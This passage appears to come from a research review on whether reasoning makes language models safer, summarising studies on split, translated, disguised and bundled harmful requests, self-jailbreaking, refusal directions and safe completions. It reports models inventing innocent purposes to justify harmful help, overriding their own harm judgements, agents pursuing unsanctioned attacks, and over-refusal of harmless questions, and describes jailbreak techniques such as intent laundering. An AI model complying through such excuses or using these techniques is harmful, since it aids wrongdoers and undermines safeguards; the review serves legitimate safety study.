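When a request appeared in one piece, the same model gave safe replies at least 98% of the time at its standard setting, even in the longest text. More effort therefore recovered much of the safety lost by splitting the request. With no surrounding text, nearly all the improvement came from raising the effort to medium. In the long text, more than a third of the replies were still unsafe at high effort.

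These safe rates somewhat overstate safety, because a reply counted as unsafe only if a judge model gave it the highest of five harmfulness scores. Replies that partly helped or misunderstood the task counted as safe. Confusion probably isn't the main reason replies counted as safe, though, because when Fu and colleagues split up harmless requests in the same ways, the smaller gpt-oss-20b pieced them together correctly 95% to 100% of the time.

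The chains of thought suggest that extra effort helped gpt-oss-20b recognise harmful requests. With 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, the model failed to recognise the assembled request as harmful in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. The share of replies in which it gave a warning but helped anyway fell less, from 20.3% to 10.0%. These counts fit well with the explanation that better recognition caused the refusals, but they don't prove it, because they only show what the reasoning looked like.

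They also help to reconcile this result with the misuse prompts that o1 kept answering. An AdvBench request is plainly harmful once reassembled, so a model benefits from more time to examine it. In the o1 experiment, the attacker had rewritten the request until it contained nothing plainly harmful.

The choice of model mattered at least as much as the effort setting. At standard settings and in the longest text, GPT-5.2 gave safe replies 75–82% of the time, depending on how the researchers split the requests, compared with 42–58% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11–17% for Gemini 3 Pro. Safety training could also help. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model averaged 82.3% and 55.0% on the split requests, up from 34.2% for the original, but they also refused 41.2% and 36.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, up from 1.6%.

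### Translated requests

Most of the evidence on translated requests compares reasoning with no reasoning. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) sent the MultiJail requests in ten languages to 61 model configurations, ten times each. Sixteen of the configurations were xAI's Grok 4 and 4.1 models, eight with reasoning and eight without.

The eight non-reasoning configurations gave harmful answers to 35.4% of the requests in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Over all sixteen configurations, the figures were 22.0% and 12.3%, so the eight reasoning configurations must have averaged about 8.6% in English and 5.8% in Bengali. The rate of harmful answers was therefore about 76% lower with reasoning in English and 69% lower in Bengali. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Grok may also differ in their training, so this comparison doesn't isolate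 the effect of thinking. Grok is also unusual in being less safe in English than in Bengali. The researchers checked that this wasn't just because Grok failed to understand the Bengali.

Extra thinking is of little use when a model reasons safely but then gives an unsafe answer. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3 8B its own English reasoning to use with translated requests, and its answers became hardly any safer. They also measured how often safe reasoning led to an unsafe answer on a translated version of AdvBench. This never happened in English, but it happened with 8.89% of the requests in Bengali and 13.97% in Nepali. Qwen's total attack success rate in Bengali was 15.38%, so more than half of its harmful Bengali answers seem to have followed safe reasoning. A longer chain of thought might make the conclusion of that reasoning more emphatic, but the conclusion was already right. The problem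 was much smaller in Gemma 4 12B, where the highest rate was 1.73%.

### Does the input have to look familiar?

In the o1 experiments, thinking longer gave the model only limited protection against images that an attacker had subtly altered. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at the start and 39% at the highest level of thinking shown. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis, which is that extra computation at answering time protects a model more when the parts of the attacked input resemble its training data.

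The reasoning is that a security instruction can help only if the model can still follow instructions while under attack. A model that has seen the parts of an unusual input may be able to handle a new combination of them. If the input is too strange for the model to represent properly, the model can't reliably apply the instruction to it, even with more thinking.

The researchers tested this on three versions of LLaVA, an open model that takes images and text. The versions had no training, a little training, or a lot of training on attacked images. Each model had to describe a photograph with an insulting message written on it, while a program adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the message. Half the tests added a security instruction to describe only the non-text parts of the image.

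The table shows how unlikely the model was to write the attacker's message, measured by the negative logarithm of its probability. A higher number means more resistance.

| Training on attacked images | After 100 steps, no instruction | After 100 steps, with instruction | After 300 steps, no instruction | After 300 steps, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
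| Light | 7.5 | 9.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Heavy | 13.5 | 21.2 | 12.4 | 21.1 |

After 300 steps, the security instruction clearly helped only the model that was already robust. It made almost no difference to the lightly trained model and seemed to harm the untrained one. Each figure averages only two runs, and the untrained model's results varied a lot between them, so the harm is less certain than the large benefit to the robust model.

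This experiment varied an instruction, not the amount of reasoning. In another experiment, McDonald and colleagues had the models reason step by step before classifying altered images. Accuracy rose from 56.0% to 65.5% in the lightly trained model and from 62.0% to 73.0% in the heavily trained one. The untrained model's rise, from 38.0% to 44.5%, was not statistically significant by the researchers' strict threshold. But its gain of 6.5 points isn't very different from the lightly trained model's 9.5, so the results from these three models support the hypothesis only mildly.

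Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter Llama by 5 points on unaltered images but by only half a point on altered ones. InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model, gained little from thousands of tokens of reasoning until researchers retrained the part that processes images to withstand attacks. After that, longer reasoning made it significantly more robust.

All of these tests used images, so applying the hypothesis to low-resource languages is an inference. If it carries over, longer thinking should help more with a simple letter code, which a model can turn back into familiar English, than with a request in Hmong. It should also help more in Zulu once a model has seen more Zulu in training. But the attacker in these experiments tuned each image against a model, while Zulu is an ordinary language, not designed to mislead. A model that understands Zulu poorly might just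 give a confused reply. The earlier results for IBM's guard model don't fully fit the hypothesis either, since reasoning helped it most in Thai, its weakest of the four languages tested, though it had almost no room to improve in English.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Anyone can download an open model and control exactly how long it thinks. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set the reasoning length at between 100 and 16,000 tokens, cutting the model off at that length and prompting it to continue if it stopped sooner.

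Judged on final answers alone, longer reasoning helped most when the prompt contained a clear rule. QwQ-32B ignored instructions planted in a document about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success rate at keeping a password secret rose from about 60% to 80%. Longer reasoning hardly changed how the models responded to openly harmful requests. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every reasoning length.

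The researchers suggest that harmful requests are too ambiguous for longer reasoning to settle. That may be part of the reason, but these requests were also stated openly, so the model had nothing to decode or assemble. The split requests were clearly harmful once the model assembled them, and more effort helped a great deal with those.

Wu and colleagues then examined the chains of thought, which many open models show to the user, and found that the relationship reversed. The reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek R1 series stayed free of the planted instructions in about 90% of cases at 100 tokens, but in under 20% at 16,000. For harmful requests, the decline was between 20% and 40%. Wu and colleagues call this an *inverse scaling law* because more computation lowers the measured robustness.

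Their explanation is that every step is another chance to write something unsafe. If each token carries the same small risk $p$, the chance of at least one unsafe token in a chain of $L$ tokens is

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If the risk is 0.01% per token, the total risk is about 1% over a chain of 100 tokens, 9.5% over 1,000, and 80% over 16,000.

The risk of unsafe content varies along a reasoning chain. It may be low after an early decision to refuse, and may rise with each sentence once the model starts working on a harmful task. Still, a longer chain contains everything in the shorter one, so the chance that it includes something unsafe can't fall as it grows. Part of the inverse law therefore follows from how risk is measured, but the experiments also show that the increase is large in practice.

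The harm from unsafe content in a model's reasoning depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the final output, so the instruction does little damage if it affects only the reasoning. A password that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. Visible reasoning about a harmful request can also contain usable details, even if the model then refuses.

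Hiding the reasoning removes only some of the risk. Some models can call outside tools while they think, so an unsafe step may have an effect before the final answer. The researchers simulated this by telling open models that they could make such calls. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of attacks Phi-4-reasoning withstood fell from 100% to about 87%. In a public competition, people also extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

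### Small amounts of thinking in newer models

Two tests of newer OpenAI models suggest that the first few steps of reasoning may matter most. Both tests used misleading text from a third party, not harmful requests from the user. In *Too Fast to Doubt?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna to do simple calculations with figures from a web page. A comment on the page either stated a false answer or misstated what the figures meant.

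With reasoning switched off, the model chose the attacker's answer on 34 of 96 misleading pages. With low-effort reasoning, it did so on 16. Adding an instruction to carefully weigh outside claims reduced these counts to 19 without reasoning and 4 with low-effort reasoning. The low-effort chains of thought averaged only about 30 tokens.

The same instruction was less reliable in four models built to make quick decisions without written reasoning. It made all four less likely to accept a false answer. But as with the altered images, a warning didn't always help, and three of the models became more likely to accept a false account of the figures. For one of the three, Jev 1.13, the second attack's success rate rose from 60.7% to 66.7%.

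Raising effort from low to high gave much less protection in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), which used a language model trained to write planted instructions. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Terra succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The attacking model had no further training for each effort level, so one trained against high effort might have narrowed this small gap.

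## When does a model's own reasoning lead it to comply?

A reasoning model can reason its way out of refusing a harmful request, even when the user writes in plain English and gives no reason for the request. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found this in models trained on harmless reasoning problems in mathematics, science or code. In one example, a user asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop. The model wrote that card theft was a serious crime, then reasoned that the user might be "a security professional trying to test defenses" and supplied a plan, although the user hadn't mentioned security work.

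Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking* because the model generates the kind of pretext that an attacker would otherwise have to write. Other pretexts besides a benign purpose were that the request was hypothetical, fictional or educational, that answering it might do some good, or that the activity might be legal somewhere.

### How often models invent excuses

The nine models had between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and came from several developers. Some had learned to reason by imitating worked solutions and others through reinforcement learning. Before reasoning training, the models gave harmful answers to the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT less than 5% of the time, compared with 60% to 95% afterward. The judge applied the same low bar to both versions, counting an answer as harmful if it contained even one useful detail.

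Self-jailbreaking can't be the whole explanation, because it appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. The training also seems to have made the models more compliant in general. One of them, s1.1 7B, is a version of Qwen2.5 7B fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning problems. Its activations already leaned towards compliance at the end of the prompt, before it had written any reasoning. Yong and Bach didn't find phrases typical of self-jailbreaking, such as "maybe the user", in those 1,000 problems, so the model probably didn't copy its justifications from them.

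To find out how the excuses affect the model's activations, they calculated one direction for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness, using a subtraction like the one that gives the refusal direction. They then measured the activations before and after self-jailbreaking sentences in 102 hand-checked cases. On average, these sentences raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the perceived harmfulness score by 2.9. When the model rewrote the sentence until it contained no excuse, compliance changed by only −0.2 and perceived harmfulness by only 0.1.

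Pushing the activations back towards perceived harmfulness after an excuse also restored many refusals, which is good evidence that the excuses influence the answer. Whether s1.1 represented the requests as harmful before it began reasoning is less clear, because two ways of calculating the harmfulness direction suggested opposite answers. Both showed a drop in perceived harmfulness when the model made an excuse.

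### Misreading, excusing and overriding

Suppose parents tell a babysitter not to hand out sweets after dinner, and the child asks for *Gummibärchen*. The babysitter might hand some over because they don't know the German word for gummy bears, which is the only case where a dictionary would help. They might know the word but think the child wants the sweets for a counting game. Or they might know that the rule forbids it and hand them over anyway, perhaps adding that sweets are bad for teeth.

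A model can misread the underlying request, as ChatGLM did when it mistook an order to clear out a neighbourhood for a request for a considerate demolition plan, though it still refused. A self-jailbreaking model reads the request correctly but assumes a good purpose. Other models recognise the harm and answer anyway, without any excuse. Decoding or translating a request in the chain of thought can prevent only the misreading.

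Excusing and overriding overlap. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had also written that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models whether the StrongREJECT requests were safe, the models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. That test contained only harmful requests, so it could not detect false alarms. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, using a measure that also penalises false alarms, on which seven reasoning models scored nearly perfectly.

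Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HarmThoughts*, collected 1,018 harmful or partly harmful chains of thought from four open models and had a language model label all 56,931 sentences. In 780 sentences, the reasoning model justified helping by assuming the user had a benign motive. In 296, it recognised that it should refuse but overrode that judgement. But in 70% of the chains that reached harmful content, the model had simply started on the task, with no excuse, override or concern about safety in the five sentences before that content. Some of these chains may have contained an excuse earlier, since the chains in the dataset averaged 56 sentences.

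A model can also show concern throughout its reasoning and still comply. Rowney and Ying (2026), in *Distractor-Based Jailbreaking Attacks in Language Models*, counted words in the chains of thought of two small models after successful jailbreaks. The DeepSeek model used the word "ethical" more than thirty times as often as it did with harmless requests, and the Mistral model more than a hundred times as often. So the models gave the jailbreak requests more ethical scrutiny than harmless ones. But the word counts don't show what the models concluded, or whether they scrutinised these requests less than the ones they refused.

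In and colleagues prompted reasoning models to analyse the user's intent before answering, in the style of Intention Analysis. When a user asked for a sexist email about a colleague, the model wrote that such an email would be unethical and could amount to harassment, but then wrote it anyway because the user had requested it. Even with the prompt, harmful answers remained at a substantial rate across the models. Similarly, MPT wasn't safe under the original method, despite its perfect recognition score.

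The pattern also appears in frontier models acting as agents. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the models had explicitly considered real-world harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they went ahead with an unsanctioned attack.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

A model can recognise that a request is harmful and still not refuse it, because its internal representations of harmfulness and refusal are partly separate. In a chat model, a few fixed marker tokens come between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the activations at the last token of the message with those at the last marker. They looked especially at cases where the model mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

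At the end of the message, the model's activations grouped requests by harmfulness, so the harmful requests it answered lay near the harmful ones it refused. By the last marker, a few tokens later, the activations grouped requests by whether the model would answer or refuse, and those harmful requests lay near the harmless ones it answered.

Zhao and colleagues then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To distinguish their effects, the researchers included a question with each harmless request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left it unchanged.

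A reader of the LessWrong post on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* pointed out that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by eliciting the words of a refusal. If so, it might have kept the answer at "No" just by making that word more likely. The switch to "Certainly" is better evidence, because a direction that only triggered refusals wouldn't produce it.

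The harm signal also remained when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests. A detector they built from this signal caught 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%.

Different jailbreaks disturb different signals. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a role-play attack left the harmfulness signal in Llama 3.1 8B intact but suppressed refusal, which resembles an override. An attack that hides the request in code suppressed both signals, which looks more like a misreading. In both cases, signs of harm reappeared while the model was writing its harmful answer, though more weakly for the code attack.

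Their repair trains the two signals to respond together. For a harmful prompt, part of the training penalty is

$$\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ measure how strongly the activations point along the two directions, and $m$ is a target. If $m$ were 0.5, a prompt that scored 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal would incur a penalty of 0.4, all of it for the missing refusal signal. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Average attack success rates fell to less than a quarter of their original level on both Llama and Qwen, and over-refusal didn't rise. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so some of the gain may come from those. Neither model writes a chain of thought before answering, so recognition can lead to refusal without any extra reasoning.

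### Where a chain of thought loses the refusal

Long reasoning gives recognition and refusal more room to come apart. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to estimate, from an activation $h$, the probability that a model would refuse:

$$P(\text{refusal}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are numbers the classifier learned from 256 examples. The researchers applied the classifier to every token in models' chains of thought about harmful requests. In models that often gave harmful answers, the score rose and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply at the last few tokens, which are fixed markers that end the reasoning. The researchers call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Safer models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

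The researchers describe the high score as an intention to refuse. But the classifier was trained on harmful requests that models refused and ordinary requests that models answered, so it couldn't distinguish harmfulness from refusal. The models may have recognised the harm all along and never formed much of an intention to refuse.

Part of the drop comes from a small number of attention heads, the units that carry information forward from earlier text. Switching off the 3% of heads that most suppressed refusal reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the drop smaller and refusals more common. Yong and Bach cite an earlier finding that reasoning models become much safer when forced not to think, and suggest this is because the models have no chance to justify complying.

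The cliff may only reveal a decision the model has already made. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) had four reasoning models write five chains of thought for each of 1,946 requests, then five answers for each chain. Answers that followed the same chain were much more alike than answers that followed different chains, so the text of the reasoning affects whether the model refuses.

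They then cut chains off after each sentence and let the model continue. In DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the models with a refusal cliff, the first sentence often determined whether the model complied. For a request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 attempts when the chain began by noting that someone was asking for this, but nearly always complied when it began with the model trying to figure out how someone might do it. This would fit the many chains in *HarmThoughts* that went straight to the task. The researchers chose the 32 requests in this test because the reasoning made a large difference, so the first sentence probably matters less for most requests.

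The outcome developed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. Longer reasoning still isn't always safer, because it gives a model more chances to write something unsafe. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that long reasoning about unrelated matters can weaken refusal.

### Is the reasoning just badly trained?

Someone who favours reasoning as a defence could reply that these models never learned to reason about whether to help. In mathematics and code, good reasoning ends in a solution, so a model trained on those subjects learns to understand the problem and solve it. If this is why they comply, teaching them to assess the request before answering should help.

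In and colleagues tested this with examples in which the model restates the request, says in one sentence whether it is harmful and why, and then either refuses or solves the problem. The table gives percentages for two of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models. "Harmful" is the average share of harmful requests answered across six tests, "refused" is the share of XSTest's harmless questions refused, and "accuracy" is the average on mathematics and coding.

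| Training | 7B, harmful | 7B, refused | 7B, accuracy | 8B, harmful | 8B, refused | 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.2 | 0.0 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 0.4 | 58.1 |
| 40,000 examples of R1's own reasoning, filtered for safety | 70.3 | 0.8 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 0.4 | 56.7 |
| 1,000 examples with refusals but no real reasoning | 6.8 | 29.2 | 55.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 54.1 |
| 1,000 examples with harm assessment | 14.3 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 59.8 |
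| 3,000 examples with harm assessment | 10.4 | 2.4 | 70.5 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 58.7 |

The reply is at least partly right. A small amount of training removed most of the harmful answers without much loss of accuracy, and with 3,000 examples the models refused few harmless questions. Leaving the harm assessment out of the 1,000 examples roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers in the 7B model and tripled it in the 8B, so the assessment helps. Imitating R1's usual reasoning helped little, even with forty times as many examples.

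But training on refusals with almost no reasoning made the models nearly as safe as training on harm assessments did, and made the 7B model safer. Assessing harm mainly helped by preserving the models' ability and, with enough examples, avoiding over-refusal. When the smaller set had 500 harmless examples instead of 100, both models went back to answering about 73% of the harmful requests, so learning to assess harm doesn't protect a model by itself.

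Yong and Bach's fix makes it even harder to attribute safety to better reasoning. They retrained s1.1 7B on its 1,000 original problems plus just 50 randomly chosen examples from STAR-1, the set of safety examples with policy-based reasoning. The attack success rate on StrongREJECT fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and accuracy on mathematics and science held up. But about 37% of the safe replies still followed chains of thought that contained self-jailbreaking attempts. The retrained model still often invented innocent purposes for requests, but it had become less compliant and stopped acting on them.

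Yin and colleagues also needed relatively few examples. They chose the 700, out of about 40,000, on which the refusal score fell furthest. Training on those cut attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a set of plain harmful requests, from about 32% to between 3% and 5%. Their main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples. The careful selection may matter less than it seems, given how much 50 random examples helped s1.1.

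Disguised requests remain harder to defend against. The retrained s1.1 still gave harmful answers to 19.7% of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak, down from 90.7%. For a similar Llama model, using all of STAR-1 instead of 50 examples only lowered the rate from 24.6% to 21.4%. Yong and Bach conclude that the training needs to include disguised requests as well as plain ones. Ordinary refusal training failed because of the same gap in coverage, so models taught to reason about safety still need varied examples.

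The repairs are also largely untested on translated requests. Yong and Bach worked mainly in English, and the multilingual test that In and colleagues used measures knowledge of Chinese exam subjects, not refusal. Fifty English examples may be enough to stop a model from acting on its excuses for complying with English requests, but nobody has shown that they also work for requests in Zulu.

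## Can a model know the user's purpose from the text?

Even a model that decodes every cipher and reads every language can't always tell a user's purpose from the text, because it can't see who is writing, and people with different purposes can send the same message. Suppose a family's chatbot keeps track of household items, and someone asks it from a shared tablet, "Where did we put the birthday presents?" The message could come from a parent who wants to wrap them or a child who wants to peek.

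Let $U$ be the user's purpose, $x$ the text and $c$ the model's chain of thought. The model writes $c$ from $x$ alone, so

$$P(U\mid x,c)=P(U\mid x)$$

More reasoning can correct a poor estimate of this probability, for example when the model notices a clue it had missed, but it can't change the probability itself. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) states this limit explicitly.

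A model that sees only the text can't distinguish between people who send the same text for different purposes. If it answers a given text with probability $a$, it answers a share $a$ of the people who send that text with bad intentions and refuses a share $1-a$ of those who send it with good ones. These two error rates always add up to 100%, so the model separates the two groups no better than a coin toss would. Refusing more often lowers the first error rate and raises the second by the same amount.

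### How a clue helps and then stops helping

Real messages usually contain clues. Suppose that parents send 90% of the messages about presents and children 10%, and that half of the parents add "I need to wrap them" but only 5% of the children do. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a message with this phrase came from a child:

$$\frac{P(\text{child}\mid\text{phrase})}{P(\text{parent}\mid\text{phrase})}=\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times\frac{0.05}{0.5}=\frac{1}{90}$$

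The phrase cuts the probability that the user is a child from 10% to about 1%. But anyone can type it, and children who learn that it works will start to use it.

| Share of children who add the phrase | Probability of a child, with phrase | Probability of a child, without phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 17.4% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 18.2% | 0% |

Once children add the phrase as often as parents do, it carries no information, and the estimate returns to 10% with or without it. If every child adds it but only some parents do, the honest parents who use it seem more likely to be children.

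Whether a 10% chance that the user is malicious is too high depends on the benefit and harm of answering. If a helpful answer gives an honest user benefit $B$ and does harm $H$ when the user is malicious, answering is worthwhile when $0.9B>0.1H$, which means the harm is less than nine times the benefit. Requests about birthday presents probably meet this condition, but requests about nerve agents certainly don't.

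Xu and colleagues tested how well a model can judge motivation from the text of a request. They used a second copy of each model as a filter, which rated each request from 0 (definitely harmful) to 4 (definitely harmless), and they blocked requests rated below 2. They told the filter that users might want something harmful, but didn't describe any particular jailbreak. The table gives averages over 11 models and 100 harmful requests for five of the eight disguises.

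| Disguise | Success without filter | Passed the filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request placed inside program code | 61.27% | 2.09% | 1.73% |
| Rearranged text | 48.18% | 1.64% | 0.91% |
| CipherChat | 49.36% | 15.55% | 10.23% |
| Novel writing | 54.11% | 49.64% | 34.64% |
| Question about the past | 56.55% | 75.09% | 42.78% |

Most of the disguises in this report are themselves a clue to the user's purpose, because few people with an ordinary question scramble it first. Models that answered such requests could often recognise them when asked to judge them. The filter did badly when a request looked like one an honest person might send. GPT-5, for example, passed a question about extortion in earlier times because the historical setting suggested an academic interest.

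However, the study included no harmless requests, so it's unclear how many programmers, puzzle fans and novelists the filter would have blocked. The success rates may also be too high, since the judge saw only the reply and counted it as a success if it contained any information that somebody might plausibly misuse.

People don't agree about ambiguous requests either. Xu and colleagues showed 95 people seven requests with an innocent explanation attached or implied, and asked whether a model should respond. When someone who feared being manipulated asked about common manipulation tactics, 49.5% leaned towards answering and 12.6% towards refusing. When someone asked out of curiosity how a person had made a bomb in a school laboratory, 66.3% leaned towards refusing. When a parent asked for a list of pornographic sites to block, 72.6% leaned towards refusing.

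### Taking out the alarming words

The wording in the standard sets of harmful test requests makes the purpose obvious. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that AdvBench and HarmBench, two of the most widely used sets, are full of expressions such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". People who want to hide their purpose rarely use such expressions.

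The researchers had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without these expressions while keeping the harmful aim and all the relevant details. Sometimes it also replaced real people or institutions with fictional ones. They call this *intent laundering*. The table shows each set's average attack success rate over ten models.

| Request set | Original wording | First rewrite | After further rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
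| AdvBench | 3.86% | 87.54% | 96.47% |
| HarmBench | 10.55% | 79.10% | 91.60% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.54% | 88.06% | 97.95% |

GPT-4o had refused every original AdvBench request but gave harmful answers to 81% of the rewritten ones. The scoring was stricter for the rewritten requests, because an answer counted only if it served the original aim and would be usable in the real world. But GPT-5.1 was also the judge, and it might have repeated its own mistakes about whether a rewrite had kept the original aim.

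Golchin and Wetter also ran the models with little or no reasoning. They set Gemini 3 Pro to low effort, turned reasoning off for Gemini 2.5 Flash and used a version of Grok 4 that doesn't reason. They argue that the task needs no advanced reasoning, but their experiment can't show whether more reasoning would have uncovered the aim behind the neutral words. It might have for some rewrites. Others could have come from a game designer or a novelist, and no amount of reasoning could have told those users apart from an attacker. The study had no matching set of honest requests, so it can't show how many rewrites were of each kind.

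The result means that a high refusal rate on safety benchmarks may mostly measure how a model reacts to alarming words. The benchmarks also contain many similar requests. At a strict similarity threshold, over 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-copies of another request in the set. At a looser threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the 520 requests after removing duplicates.

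Many of the studies of translated and encoded requests used AdvBench, including the one that found a 79% success rate for low-resource languages. Those results still show that changing the language can get an openly harmful request past a model. But AdvBench's 520 requests amount to far fewer independent tests, and a fix that makes models refuse translated AdvBench requests again may not work on translated requests in neutral words. Golchin and Wetter, who had no access to companies' internal tests or safety training data, suspect that both rely on the same alarming words. That would explain why models from so many developers failed similarly.

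### Hiding one task among others

An attacker can also leave the harmful request in the text and surround it with innocent ones. Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, use information theory to work out how much such a bundle reveals. They start from a collection of $n$ tasks, where task $i$ has a probability $\epsilon_i$ of being harmful in the eyes of some judge. The *prior* is the average over the whole collection, and the *posterior* is the average over the tasks in the bundle:

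$$\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\epsilon_i,\qquad r=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in\text{bundle}}\epsilon_i$$

where $k$ is the number of tasks in the bundle. If $r=\rho$, which the researchers call *prior–posterior matching*, seeing the bundle leaves the estimated probability of harm where it was. For example, suppose one task in a collection of ten has a probability of 0.82 and the other nine have 0.02 each. The prior is then 0.10. The suspicious task and two of the others have an average of about 0.29, and only the full collection gets down to 0.10.

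The main theoretical result is that deciding whether a bundle below a given size can match the prior exactly is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This does little to help defenders, because an attacker doesn't need an exact match to pass a filter that blocks anything above a threshold, and Tian and Tandon prove that finding the smallest bundle below a threshold is easy.

The calculation assumes that every task in a bundle is equally likely to be the one the user really wants, which lets an attacker hide a suspicious task among ordinary ones. If a filter instead judged each task separately and acted on the worst, the suspicious task in the example would still score 0.82. The harmful request is in the text, so a model that checks each task can find it. Bundling is therefore closer to disguising a request than to hiding a purpose, unlike splitting a task across conversations.

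The researchers combined each of 100 harmful requests with up to five of 50 harmless language exercises, such as translating a sentence. A language model wrote each combination as one query. Qwen3 4B gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests alone, 86% with one exercise added, and 96% with up to five. For a version of the same model with different later training, the rates were 0%, 35% and 73%. Other small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, reached 96% or higher with up to five exercises.

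Part of this rise comes from extra attempts. Each harmful request was tried once on its own but 20 times at each bundle size, and one success was enough to count. The experiment didn't include a comparison with 20 reworded versions without the added tasks. It also didn't test exact matching, because matching a mix with 10% harmful requests would typically have taken about ten tasks.

On average, answers also carried out the harmful request less fully in larger bundles. Mistral 7B's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.233 for the harmful request alone to 0.061 with five added tasks, and Qwen3 8B's fell from 0.128 to 0.068. These averages include failed attempts, so the drop may be smaller among successful answers.

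### Judging the answer instead of the person

A model that can't tell from the text who is asking can still control what it says. The family's chatbot could reply that the presents are somewhere safe and the wrapping paper is in the hall cupboard. This gives a parent some help without helping a child find the presents. The reply loses part of the benefit $B$ in the earlier inequality but removes nearly all of the harm $H$, so the estimate of the user's purpose matters much less.

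OpenAI built this idea into GPT-5 as *safe completions*. Yuan and colleagues designed the method for *dual-use* requests, which can serve legitimate or harmful ends depending on how much detail the answer contains. Most risky biology questions are dual-use. A model that can only comply or refuse must either turn away students and researchers or give everyone the full procedure.

The training starts like deliberative alignment, which taught the model to either comply or refuse. The new examples offer three options: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and suggests alternatives. Under the new rules, the model considers whether its answer would make wrongdoing materially easier, rather than whether the user wants instructions for wrongdoing.

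Reinforcement learning then scores each answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A detailed but dangerous answer might score $h=1$ and $s=0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h=0.1$ and $s=1$ earns 0.1, and a safe general answer with $h=0.6$ and $s=1$ earns 0.6. Useful alternatives also count as helpful, so the model can earn a good reward even when it declines the request.

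o3 had fully answered the question about setting off a firework charge. GPT-5 declined to give currents or battery types. It instead pointed to the manufacturer's data sheets and the relevant safety standards, and offered a circuit template without numbers. An honest technician therefore gets less help from GPT-5 than from o3, which is hard to avoid when an attacker can send the same question.

The researchers compared o3 with GPT-5 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. GPT-5's safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the researchers also trained two smaller models that differed only in that training. The one trained with safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest, except that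 it was slightly less safe on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

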